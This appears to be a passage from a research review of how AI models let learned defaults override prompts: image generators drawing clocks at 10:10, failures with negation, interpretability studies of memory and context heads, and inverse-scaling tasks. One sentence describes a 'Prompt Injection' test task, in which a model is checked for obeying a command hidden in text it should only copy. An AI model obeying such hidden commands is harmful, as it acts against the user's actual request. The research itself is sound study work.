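*Testing Gemini 3 Pro* (Batra, December 2025) reported that the model correctly counted the altered parts in four home-made drawings, including a cat with six legs. This is weak evidence that the problem had gone away, because such drawings may not trigger the model's default answer. The cat was made of ovals and straight lines, with "Count carefully!" printed below it, and nothing identified a shoe with two stripes as an Adidas.

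Alzahrani and colleagues tested two commercial models from mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of all 16 models on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones. Both commercial models did worse on altered pictures than two much smaller open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). The researchers turned reasoning off, so these scores measure quick answers, not the best the models can do. Developers have since released stronger models, which may score differently.

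## Drawing what an object usually looks like

Image generators also fall back on the usual version of an object. If a user asks for a clock showing 2:35, many draw one showing 10:10, the time on almost every watch in advertisements. The model has no input picture to misread, but it may be unable to draw what the user described, which can look like an override.

### From prompt to picture

Most text-to-image models are *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise from pictures. During training, developers add random noise to a captioned picture, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. To draw a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of several steps. It usually works on a compressed version of the picture, which another network expands into pixels at the end.

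The *text encoder*, which converts the prompt into numbers, can fail to preserve an unusual request. If "a mouse chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a mouse" produce nearly the same numbers, the rest of the model cannot distinguish them. Even if the encoder does distinguish them, the denoising network may have learned from pictures in which cats nearly always do the chasing. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Rare-to-Frequent*, note that the early denoising steps mostly settle rough features such as shape, and later ones details such as texture. A default set early is therefore presumably hard to undo.

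The model also uses *guidance* to push the picture towards the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed the standard method. Developers leave out the caption for some training examples, so the network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. When drawing, the model combines the two predictions at every step:

ε̃ = (1 + *w*) ε(*z*, *c*) − *w* ε(*z*).

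Here *z* is the noisy picture, *c* is the prompt, and each ε is a noise prediction. The weight *w* sets how much the model exaggerates the difference made by the prompt. If one number in the prediction is 0.5 with the prompt and 0.2 without it, a weight of 0 gives 0.5 and a weight of 2 gives 1.1. With higher weights, pictures tend to match the prompt more clearly but vary less.

Guidance can only exaggerate a difference that the network already makes. In terms of odds, its effect is roughly

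odds after guidance = odds with the prompt × (odds with the prompt / odds without it)<sup>*w*</sup>.

Suppose a network's odds of drawing a 10:10 clock rather than a 2:35 clock are 100 to 1 without a prompt, and 4 to 1 when the prompt asks for 2:35. With a guidance weight of 1, the odds of 10:10 become 4 × 4/100 = 0.16, or about 6 to 1 in favour of 2:35. If the prompt leaves the odds at 100 to 1, they stay there whatever the weight. The numbers are invented and real networks follow the formula only approximately, but the example shows why turning up the guidance may not help.

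### Clocks that show ten past ten

In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 models for pictures of three identical clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. Cazzaniga then asked the 20 most current models for clocks at 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. One prompt gave the times in digits, another described where each hand should point, and a third added a drawn diagram to that description. Two AI models that were not given the requested times read the clocks, and they agreed on 96% of them.

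Eighteen of the models accepted a diagram as input. These models got all three clocks right in 38% of pictures when the prompt gave the times in digits, 33% when it described the hands, and 75% when it included a diagram of them.

Counting clocks one by one, the 20 models drew 43% correctly from digits and set 25% to 10:10. The default time made up 44% of the wrong clocks, compared with about 1% if the hands had pointed in random directions. Over half of the errors were something else, such as swapped hands. The results also varied widely between models:

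| Model | Clocks at 10:10, no time requested (of 27) | Pictures fully correct, digits (of 9) | Pictures fully correct, diagram (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 | 7 | 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 | 0 | 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 | 0 | 3 |
| Krea 2 | 21 | 0 | 0 |

Seedream 5 Pro defaults strongly to 10:10, but not when the prompt gives a time. Ideogram 4.5 seldom draws 10:10 even when the prompt gives no time, yet it never drew all three requested times correctly from digits, so its main problem is probably not the default. MAI Image 2.5 is the clearest case of the default overriding the prompt. It set every clock to 10:10 whether the prompt gave no time, a time in digits or a description, but it drew all the requested times once it had a diagram. It could evidently draw those hand positions,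 although some models also copied the diagram's plain style, which may have made the task easier.

In an earlier trial, six pictures had the requested time printed on the dial, such as in a date window, while the hands showed 10:10. In those cases the text encoder had preserved the requested time, at least as a string of characters, but that time had not affected the hands.

The best models of 2026 largely avoid the clock problem. On a second platform, GPT 2.5 Sunburst, GPT 2.5 Flare and Seedream 5 Pro each got all 18 pictures right when the prompt gave the time in digits. However, all of these tests used the same three clock times, and other current models still fail. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) found 10:10 on 48.0% of clocks from Flux.2 and 47.0% of those from Google's Nano Banana, even though the requested time varied.

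### Missing concepts and displaced ones

A model may fail to draw a hairy frog because it never learned to combine hair with frogs, or because it can combine them but associates frogs more strongly with smooth skin. A model that succeeds without further training cannot have lacked the concept altogether. *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023) reports such successes with carefully chosen starting noise.

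Park and colleagues also left the model unchanged. In their method, R2F, a language model finds a more common prompt with the same attribute, such as "furry dog" for "furry frog". The image model alternates between the two prompts in the early steps and finishes with the original one. They tested this on RareBench, a set of 320 prompts for unusual combinations. The table shows how well people thought the pictures fit the prompt, as average ratings out of 100, for two ordinary models and for R2F with Stable Diffusion 3.0 (SD 3.0). The ratings are not percentages of correct pictures.

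| Type of prompt | Example | SD 3.0 | FLUX | R2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | A hairy frog | 66.9 | 63.8 | 86.3 |
| Shape | A banana-shaped apple | 79.0 | 70.0 | 80.6 |
| Texture | A tiger-striped lizard | 62.7 | 61.7 | 71.5 |
| Action | A yawning crab | 73.3 | 67.1 | 79.4 |
| Relation | A thorny snake coiling around a star-shaped drum | 55.2 | 50.6 | 57.9 |

The large gain for properties suggests that SD 3.0 already had much of what it needed to draw them. Gains for shapes and relations were small, so we can infer less about those. The ratings also don't show whether a failed picture of a hairy frog showed an ordinary frog or was just badly drawn.

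In another experiment, Park and colleagues asked SD 3.0 to draw flower-patterned animals. It did worse with animals that were rarer in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned pictures, which is consistent with an effect of frequency. However, rare animals may be harder to draw even without the flower pattern.

The mathematical explanation assumes that the model is uncertain about the unusual attribute but not biased towards a wrong one. A related common prompt then helps by making the attribute more definite. This assumption fits a poorly learned concept better than one displaced by a more common concept. The difference matters when the common prompt itself describes the competing concept.

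### Horses that ride astronauts

Reversing who does what in a prompt makes the usual scene compete with the requested one. Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested ten actions, including chasing and riding, in their usual and reversed directions. A vision-language model scored how well each picture matched both the requested description and its reverse. Their examples of failures include a horse riding an astronaut, but the scores combine all ten actions.

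When the prompt asked for the usual direction, DALL-E 3's pictures scored 88.3 for matching the usual description and 60.6 for matching the reversed one. When the prompt asked for the reversed direction, the scores were 84.9 and 68.9. Reversing the request had little effect, and the pictures still matched the usual description better. All five models showed this pattern.

These scores can't be converted into a failure rate. They may exaggerate the bias, since the grader could itself favour "a cat chasing a mouse" whatever the picture shows, just as the models that miscounted legs favoured the usual number.

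The best evidence for displacement is that models could draw a mouse chasing a boy but not a mouse chasing a cat. Both scenes are unusual, but only the second reverses a very common one, a cat chasing a mouse. Malakouti and Kovashka conclude that the common scene interferes with drawing the rare one. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not count the phrases in the training data, and a boy and a mouse may also be easier to tell apart than a cat and a mouse, which are both small and furry.

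Using R2F with SDXL, an older open model, lowered the grader's score for the requested, reversed description from 56.6 to 43.4. Malakouti and Kovashka instead trained SDXL further on pictures such as a mouse chasing a boy and a girl chasing a cat. This lowered the score for the unwanted usual description from 79.7 to 65.8, but raised the score for the requested one only from 56.6 to 57.9. People still preferred the further-trained model's pictures to the original's in 69% of comparisons.

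All five models are now old, and without a comparable test of the 2026 models it is unclear whether this failure has gone.

### Objects the prompt rules out

*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that asked for something with prompts that excluded it, such as a rural road with an ambulance and the same road without one. People judged 300 pairs for each of two open models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, and saw the excluded thing in 87.3% of the pictures meant to leave it out. That figure includes some prompts that excluded a state instead of an object, as in "unopened pitcher plant".

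Two commercial models, GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, did better than open models on an automatic measure of how much the excluded thing faded, where 1 is perfect. On identical prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and three open models averaged 0.027. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had a similar lead. People count far more successes than the measure detects, so the ratio between scores is more informative than the low scores. Midjourney v7 did no better than the open models.

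*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models with matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". The cup had to appear in both cases, so a model could not succeed by leaving it out. Average accuracy on colours fell from 85.0% to 31.3% when the prompt negated the colour.

A model that ignored the colour would usually pass the second test, because most colours are not red. The low score suggests that mentioning red made a red cup more likely. This default comes from the link between the word "red" and the colour, not from how cups usually look. One plausible reason is that captions rarely mention what a picture lacks.

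Negation caused a smaller drop in accuracy on whether two objects were near or far apart, from 45.8% to 43.2%, but models were already poor at the positive version.

Elfatairy and colleagues also compared an old model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a version whose text encoder had extra training on negation. Accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two versions used different guidance weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect, but it suggests that a better encoder is not enough if the rest of the model cannot use the distinction between positive and negated statements. Open models from 2026 still have this problem. FLUX.2-dev had the highest accuracy on single positive statements, at 76.3%, but fell to 42.6% on negated ones.

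### Full wine glasses and extra rings

The partly full wine glass is probably the best-known example of an image default, but the evidence for it is anecdotal. Photographs usually show wine glasses partly full, and users have reported that generators draw them that way even when asked for a full one. Cazzaniga mentions the case without giving a rate. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) includes a coffee cup filled to the brim among its examples of failures by commercial models, but the examples don't show how common such failures are.

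*UReason* (2026) gives an example of the opposite mistake. The prompt described a cup as empty except for ice, and the model added brown liquid. The prompt also mentioned a finished drink, so the model may have drawn the drink because the text named it rather than because such cups usually contain one.

A controlled test could ask for several fill levels in both wine glasses and beer glasses. If a model fills the beer glass to the brim but not the wine glass, it can draw a full glass, so the usual picture of wine must be overriding the instruction. Without such a test, a few successful pictures from a 2026 model would not show that the problem is gone.

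The evidence on altered logos is equally weak. Vo and colleagues could not reliably get an Audi logo with five rings, but they noticed this while preparing test pictures and were not measuring image generators. A proper test would also include a prompt for five plain rings in a row, because a model that cannot draw those has a problem with counting, regardless of what it has learned about Audi.

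## How recall and the prompt compete inside the network

An answer of 89 to a base-9 sum shows that the model used its default, base 10, but not how the default overrode the instruction. To find out, researchers study models with published weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because they can measure what each part of the network computes for a given prompt and change it to see whether the answer changes. Most of this work uses one-word facts and fairly small models, so it is unclear how much it explains about how a large model handles a changed rule.

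### Two routes to an answer

For each token in the prompt, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Each layer of the network updates this list by adding to it:

*x*<sup>*l*</sup> = *x*<sup>*l*−1</sup> + *a*<sup>*l*</sup> + *m*<sup>*l*</sup>.

Here *x*<sup>*l*</sup> is the list after layer *l*. The term *a*<sup>*l*</sup> comes from the layer's *attention heads*, each of which uses its own pattern of attention to collect information from earlier tokens. The term *m*<sup>*l*</sup> comes from the *feed-forward layer*, which processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. A token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its logit.

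Each layer only adds to the numbers in the list, so the final logits are, apart from a rescaling step, a sum of contributions from all the heads and feed-forward layers. Researchers can therefore estimate how much a particular head raises one answer's logit relative to another's. They can also apply the final conversion to the list at an earlier layer, a technique called the *logit lens*, to see which answer has the higher logit at that point.

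Given the prompt "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the network can arrive at "Apple" by recalling a stored association. Feed-forward layers hold much of this knowledge, and attention heads carry it to the position where the model produces its answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as a sum of contributions, in which some heads respond to the subject ("iPhone") and others to the relation ("was developed by"). These heads sometimes bring up facts other than the one requested, so a default answer might gain support merely because the prompt names a familiar subject.

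The network can also produce "Google" by copying. Some attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the same words and raise the logit of whatever followed them. Suppose that recall adds 3.0 to the logit of "Apple", copying adds 2.2 to the logit of "Google", and nothing else matters. The odds of "Apple" are then *e*<sup>3.0 − 2.2</sup>, or about 2.2 to 1, a probability of 69%. Multiplying the copying contribution by 1.5 raises it to 3.3 and lowers the probability of "Apple" to 43%.

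The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as in the earlier Bayes' rule example, because adding to a logit multiplies the odds. When the two routes are close in strength, a modest change to one can therefore reverse the answer.

### Early experiments on small models

The first studies of this competition used very small models that are now old. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" They paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts. Because the Pythia models' training text is public, they could also count how often each name occurred in it.

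The more often a country appeared in the training text, the more often the models gave its real capital. They were also less likely to copy the false capital from the prompt when that city was common in the training text. A preference for common words would have made copying more likely, so the strength of stored associations probably matters more than the frequency of the answer. A city like Beijing may be too strongly associated with its own country for the models to name it as another country's capital.

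Yu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. Among the 384 heads of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, they found a *memory head*, which favoured the real capital, and an *in-context head* (*context head* in later studies), which favoured the city in the prompt. Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 made the model give the prompt's city 86.2% of the time, up from 26%, and the real capital 4% of the time, down from 43%. It also removed the effect of country frequency.

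A negative multiplier reverses a head's contribution instead of just removing it, so the experiment shows that this head can control the answer, but not that it normally does most of the recalling. Strengthening the head had much less effect, raising the share of real capitals only to 50%. The head also promoted mainly geographical words, and the same intervention failed on a broader set of facts, where it made both kinds of answer less common.

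*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) made a stronger claim, that memory heads and context heads may have mutually exclusive roles and that the conflict arises where their information meets. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts like the iPhone example with the word "Redefine:" in front. GPT-2 small gave the copied answer 96% of the time. When the researchers multiplied two heads' attention to the false answer in the prompt by five, the share of recalled answers rose from 4% to 50%. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, changing three attention values raised the share from 30% to 50%. These interventions changed very few of the models' attention values, which number 33,264 in GPT-2 small and 270,848 in the Pythia model.

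Paying more attention to "Google" makes a model answer "Apple" because these heads lower the score of the word they attend to. In the worked sum, they would subtract from the 2.2 for copying and leave the 3.0 for recall unchanged. A default can therefore win because the network suppresses the alternative, even if recall is no stronger than usual. The intervention also made the models follow the prompt less, so it does not fix overriding.

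The two studies probably did not test instruction following. A model that answers "Warsaw" after reading that Poland's capital is London has not disobeyed an instruction, because nobody told it to accept the false statement. "Redefine:" looks more like an instruction, but Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that GPT-2 small hardly treated it as one. The model gave the true answer to 5.0% of prompts that began with "Redefine" and only 3.4% of those that began with "Fact Check", even though "Fact Check" should have encouraged it to correct the statement. When they turned the second sentence into a question, the share of true answers rose to 49.8%, although on a partly different set of prompts. GPT-2 was therefore probably completing a repeated sentence in the earlier prompts rather than obeying a redefinition.

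### Newer and larger models

Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed most of the 2024 results on GPT-2 and Pythia after removing prompts about facts the models couldn't recall. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, however, changing the most influential heads raised the share of recalled answers only from 15% to 22%. The choice between recall and the prompt may depend on more heads in this model, or the logit lens may not have identified the right ones.

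Even in GPT-2, the two heads had the most effect on prompts about cars and computers. Many of those prompts contain the true answer in the product's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (2025) also found that the heads specialize by subject, but it found more specialization in larger models, not less. The two findings are compatible if a larger model has different heads for different subjects and few that work for every subject.

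The division into memory heads and context heads has less support, because the same head can evidently favour memory in one prompt and context in another. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) studied the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2b and found four heads whose removal made it more likely to repeat a false one-sentence statement, by 11 to 18 percentage points. They then replaced the sentence with a coherent passage supporting the same false claim. With the passage, removing two of the four heads made the model less likely to repeat the claim, by 13 and 17 points.

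Interventions that work separately can also interfere with one another. With the coherent passages, removing the best head raised the probability of the true answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that changing an early layer changes the input to later heads, and therefore their behavior. The simple sum is thus useful for describing a single run of the network, but it does not reliably predict the effect of changing several parts at once.

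*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the experiment with capitals on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. In every model family, the logit lens showed no clear preference between answers until the second half of the network. Of the early findings, this one has generalized best.

The effect of frequency was less consistent. It appeared clearly in 17 of the 31 models but was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on much more text may store even rare facts firmly, or that the study's frequency counts may not match Qwen's training data because they come from a general collection of text. A simpler possibility is that these two models gave the real capital so rarely, 0.0% and 2.1% of the time with the standard question, that there was almost no variation for frequency to explain.

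Despite those low figures, both models favoured their stored knowledge when the prompt was worded differently. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement but replaced the question after it with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (and likewise for other countries). The two models then favoured the real capital 95.0% and 95.2% of the time. A rate from one wording is therefore weak evidence of how strongly a model prefers its stored knowledge in general. The change is not necessarily an error, since "Of course" might be a reasonable cue to return to the truth after a false statement.

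### Present in the network, or used by it

A model can contain the right information without using it, so a successful probe, like the one for a fifth leg, does not show what determines the answer. The logit lens has the same limitation, because an answer that researchers can read in an intermediate layer may not affect the output. To show that the network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and check whether the output changes.

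*Activation patching* does this with two runs of the same model. Suppose the picture shows a blue strawberry. In one run the prompt asks what colour this strawberry is, and in the other it asks what colour strawberries usually are. Researchers save the output of one head from the second run (the source) and insert it into the first (the target) in place of the head's own output. The rest of the network then continues as normal. If Δ is the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue", the normalized effect of the patch is

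*R* = (Δ<sub>patched</sub> − Δ<sub>target</sub>) / (Δ<sub>source</sub> − Δ<sub>target</sub>).

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means this one head reproduced the whole difference between the runs. For example, if Δ is 4 in the source run, −2 in the target run and 1 after the patch, then *R* = (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. The answer also changes from blue to red, because Δ is now positive. If the patch had brought Δ only to −0.5, the score would have been 0.25 and the answer would still have been blue. Researchers therefore usually report both the score and how often the answer changes.

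Patching shows that a component can shift the answer, but the model may not need that component. Researchers test this with *ablation*, which removes the component, for instance by setting its output to zero. Ablation can understate the component's importance if other components compensate for the loss, or overstate it if the zero disrupts the network in ways unrelated to the conflict.

### When the picture overrides a question about the usual colour

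In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built Visual CounterFact, a dataset of pictures of everyday objects with the wrong colour or relative size, such as a blue strawberry or a fly bigger than a strawberry. They asked three seven-billion-parameter vision-language models either about the object shown ("What color is this strawberry?") or about such objects in general ("What color are most strawberries?").

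The models named the colour shown in 82% to 84% of the altered pictures. When asked for the object's usual colour, they were right for 84% to 87% of the ordinary pictures but only 38% to 47% of the altered ones. They made the opposite error with extra legs, reporting the usual number when asked about the picture. One likely reason is that colour is easy to see and covers the whole object, while a model has to locate and count the legs. In terms of the worked sum, the picture contributes much more to the answer for the colour it shows than for the number of legs it shows.

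When the prompt asked one of the models, LLaVA-NeXT, for the usual colour of an altered object, the logit lens showed the correct answer, "red", gaining probability in the middle and later layers. "Blue" then overtook it near the end, so the model gave the wrong answer.

To change the model's answers, Golovanevsky and colleagues computed the average difference between its internal states for the two kinds of question and added it to the final token's state. Shifting the state towards the picture corrected an average of 92.5% of the colour answers that had wrongly followed stored knowledge, while shifting it towards stored knowledge corrected only 46% to 57% of the answers that had wrongly followed the picture.

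In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to find out why the two directions differ. The prompt again asks for an object's usual colour while the image shows another. They tested five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters on 469 recoloured objects and identified heads that shifted the answer when patched. The classified heads made up 2.5% to 4.8% of all heads and were mostly in the second half of the network. They then set the outputs of the main group to zero. The last two columns of the table show how often this changed a correct answer to the competing one.

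| Model | Usual colour, ordinary picture: correct | Usual colour, altered picture: correct | Usual-colour answers changed by ablation | Shown-colour answers changed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 95.1% | 17.7% | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 95.7% | 55.7% | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 94.7% | 21.7% | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 91.7% | 32.4% | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 93.0% | 44.6% | 88.7% | 1.7% |

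Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models follow the picture by default and need a small group of heads to answer from stored knowledge instead. The ablation results support this well, at least for colours. General damage to the network is unlikely to explain the results, because ablation almost never disrupted answers about the colour shown.

The exact size of the asymmetry is less certain. The researchers found the heads by comparing runs with the same picture and different questions, a method suited to finding heads that respond to the word "usually". When they kept the question fixed and changed the picture, ablating the heads found this way changed up to 40.6% of the answers about the colour shown. They also repeated the main test on other strange scenes, such as a snowplow clearing sand, with only 17 to 33 pictures per model. Ablation changed 38% to 59% of the answers from stored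 knowledge and 4% to 14% of the answers from the picture.

The ablation tests included only pictures for which the model had answered both questions correctly, so they show how a model gives the usual colour when instructed to, but not directly why it so often fails. The instruction also matches the default in these tests. We don't yet know whether the same heads supply the usual number of legs when nobody has asked for it, which would matter more for understanding how defaults override instructions.

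The study also gives a second reason not to equate what is readable with what is used, since the logit lens can miss heads that the model depends on. Only a few late heads wrote the answer in a form the logit lens could detect. Most of the others left no readable trace of either colour and seem to control which information reaches the answer.

In a related experiment, *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed two models pictures such as a wolf howling at the sun and had them complete "The wolf is howling at the". Attention layers tended to favour "sun" and feed-forward layers "moon", which fits the idea that feed-forward layers store knowledge and attention brings in the context. The researchers then adjusted 20 attention heads that favoured the picture and 20 that favoured common sense. In LLaVA-NeXT, this could raise the share of common-sense completions from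 about 27% to 74%, or lower it to 16%. Adjusting 100 random heads made no substantial difference. Reducing the picture heads' attention to the image left accuracy on a standard object-recognition test unchanged, so these heads were not needed for ordinary vision.

### From one-word facts to changed rules

Base-9 addition requires the model to compute an answer that appears nowhere in the prompt, rather than choose between two words. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied a simple case in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*. They gave the nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then a new sum to complete. With 16 examples, the model added the extra one 86% of the time.

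Ye and colleagues found that six attention heads in the later layers were essential. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run on ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary answer every time, whereas replacing six random heads had little effect. The model apparently works out the ordinary answer first and then applies a correction inferred from the examples, so it gives the ordinary answer if the correction fails. Each head contributes part of the correction. For instance, one raises the score of the next number up, and another lowers the score of the ordinary answer.

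The same heads contribute to base-8 addition, which needs a more complicated correction. In base 8, 60 + 16 is 76, as in base 10, so the answer needs no correction. But 25 + 16 is 43 instead of 41, which changes one digit, and 13 + 35 is 50 instead of 48, which changes both. Ye and colleagues tested 100 sums of each kind, with 32 worked examples in each prompt. The model gave the base-10 answer for 83 of the sums that needed one digit corrected and 68 of those that needed two. It also changed the answers to seven of the sums that needed no correction.

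This is more direct evidence of default errors than GPT-4's accuracy figures, which did not show how many wrong answers were the base-10 sum. It also suggests why a model might pass a comprehension check and still fail the task. The model could apply a constant correction fairly reliably, but often failed when it had to decide whether a correction was needed. However, the prompts gave only examples without stating the rule, so the model may not have worked out that the sums were in base 8. The test shows how the base-10 default can persist when the model only partly corrects for it, but it does not show how the default overrides an explicit instruction.

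Two findings seem likely to carry over to longer instructions. Models from several families resolve conflicts between recall and the prompt late in the network, and a default can remain available even while the model follows the prompt. The specific heads responsible probably do not carry over, since they already vary with the subject and the form of the prompt. Success rates on single facts probably do not either, because a long task gives the model many chances to revert to the default, as with the repeated lookups in a ThonPy program.

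Nearly all of these experiments intervene at the last token of the prompt and measure the first word or number of the answer. A model in a reasoning mode may write hundreds of tokens before it answers, and it can copy from all of them. Fouilhé and colleagues included reasoning models but limited them to ten tokens and left out the usual chat format, so their results don't show how such models behave in normal use. None of this research covers the most capable commercial models, because outside researchers cannot inspect or change their internal activations.

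## Whether larger models follow the instruction better

A larger model usually understands instructions better, but it also remembers more of its training text, so increasing size could make a model more likely either to follow the prompt or to repeat what it remembers. Size normally means the number of parameters. Some researchers instead compare models by training compute, the total amount of calculation used in training, which depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

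### What each effect predicts

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, remembering the default answer more firmly raises its prior odds, while understanding the instruction better raises the likelihood ratio in favor of the instructed answer. As models get larger, accuracy on counterfactual tasks rises if the likelihood ratio grows faster than the prior odds, and falls if it grows more slowly. Researchers call this fall *inverse scaling*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes it to larger, more confident models consistently choosing the wrong answer when that answer is the more probable text.

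The two effects may also dominate at different sizes, as in this invented example.

| Model | Odds of the default before the instruction | Likelihood ratio | Odds of the default afterwards | Probability of the instructed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 to 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1 | 43% |
| Medium | 100 to 1 | 10 | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| Large | 1,000 to 1 | 5,000 | 1 to 5 | 83% |

As models get larger, accuracy falls and then rises, a pattern known as *U-shaped scaling*. Anyone who tested only the small and medium models would wrongly expect the large one to do even worse.

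On a test with two options, a model that has learned neither the default nor the rule scores about 50% by guessing, so the small model's 43% is not a sign that it follows instructions. The medium model's lower score of 9% shows that it has learned the default, not that it has lost an ability the small model had.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The best-known results on size date from 2022 and 2023 and are now history, because the models are long out of date. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. It drew 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes. Three of the winning tasks set a strong default against an instruction:

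- *Memo Trap* asks for a famous quotation with a new ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow" followed by "heavy" instead of "fonder".
- *Redefine* gives a symbol a new meaning, such as 462 for π, and asks for its first digit.
- *Resisting Correction* asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including an error such as "prios" for "priors".

McKenzie and colleagues put a fourth task, *Prompt Injection*, in the same group. It tests whether a model obeys a command hidden in text that it should only copy. A model that fails has followed the wrong instruction rather than a default, so the task provides little evidence about whether defaults override instructions.

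For each item in the first three tasks, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to two continuations. On Memo Trap, accuracy fell steadily as models got larger in most families, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. On Redefine, the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest. People who checked a sample of each task agreed with the answer key every time, so the questions were clear. Because the contest rewarded tasks that showed inverse scaling, its results show that such tasks exist but don't show that they are common.

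Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the tasks on Google's PaLM models in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The largest PaLM model used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. The table shows accuracy with and without one solved example in the prompt.

| Task | Examples | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | None added | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
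| Memo Trap | One added | 55.9% | 38.3% | 44.1% | 57.8% |
| Redefine | None added | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Redefine | One added | 64.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Resisting Correction | None added | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Resisting Correction | One added | 95.2% | 90.9% | 96.6% | 98.4% |

Without an added example, performance on Memo Trap and Resisting Correction fell and then rose as models grew, while performance on Redefine kept falling. Of the 11 prize tasks, six showed U-shaped scaling and four still showed inverse scaling. But the largest model still scored below the smallest on all three tasks in the table. The smallest model was also trained on only 40 billion tokens, compared with 780 billion for the others, so its weaker defaults may be due as much to less training text as to its smaller size.

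Wei and colleagues suggest that the U shape arises because each task contains an easier "distractor task", such as completing the real quotation. In their account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can ignore it. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it. It fits Memo Trap, where the smallest model was close to guessing. It does not fit Resisting Correction, where the smallest model already copied 92.6% of the sentences correctly and the medium-sized models were worse than the smallest one at following the instruction.

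*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) later tested newer models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on several of these tasks. It varied how long the models reasoned rather than their size, so it doesn't extend these curves.

### Reversed labels and swapped function names

Other early results favoured larger models. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues showed models examples with reversed labels, such as favourable reviews marked "negative", and then asked them to label a new item. Each prompt had 16 examples per label and did not explain the reversal. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples should have scored well below 50%.

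OpenAI's text-davinci-002 largely followed the reversed labels. Its accuracy fell from 90.3% with ordinary labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, where a perfect reversal would have given 9.7%. Small models mostly stayed at or above chance. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override what a model has learned emerges as models get larger.

The paper's definition of size weakens this conclusion. The paper counted the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, as small because that model behaved like the small ones. OpenAI had also not published the size of text-davinci-002. The PaLM models are better evidence because they differed only in size. Their accuracy fell as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM, the same models with further training on instructions, never fell below the level of guessing. This further training therefore removed an ability that size had apparently provided.

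*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) restored much of the ability to follow reversed labels by training models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels, so they had to learn each label's meaning from the examples. At every size, these models followed reversed labels much better than ordinary instruction-trained models, although the extra training included no reversed labels.

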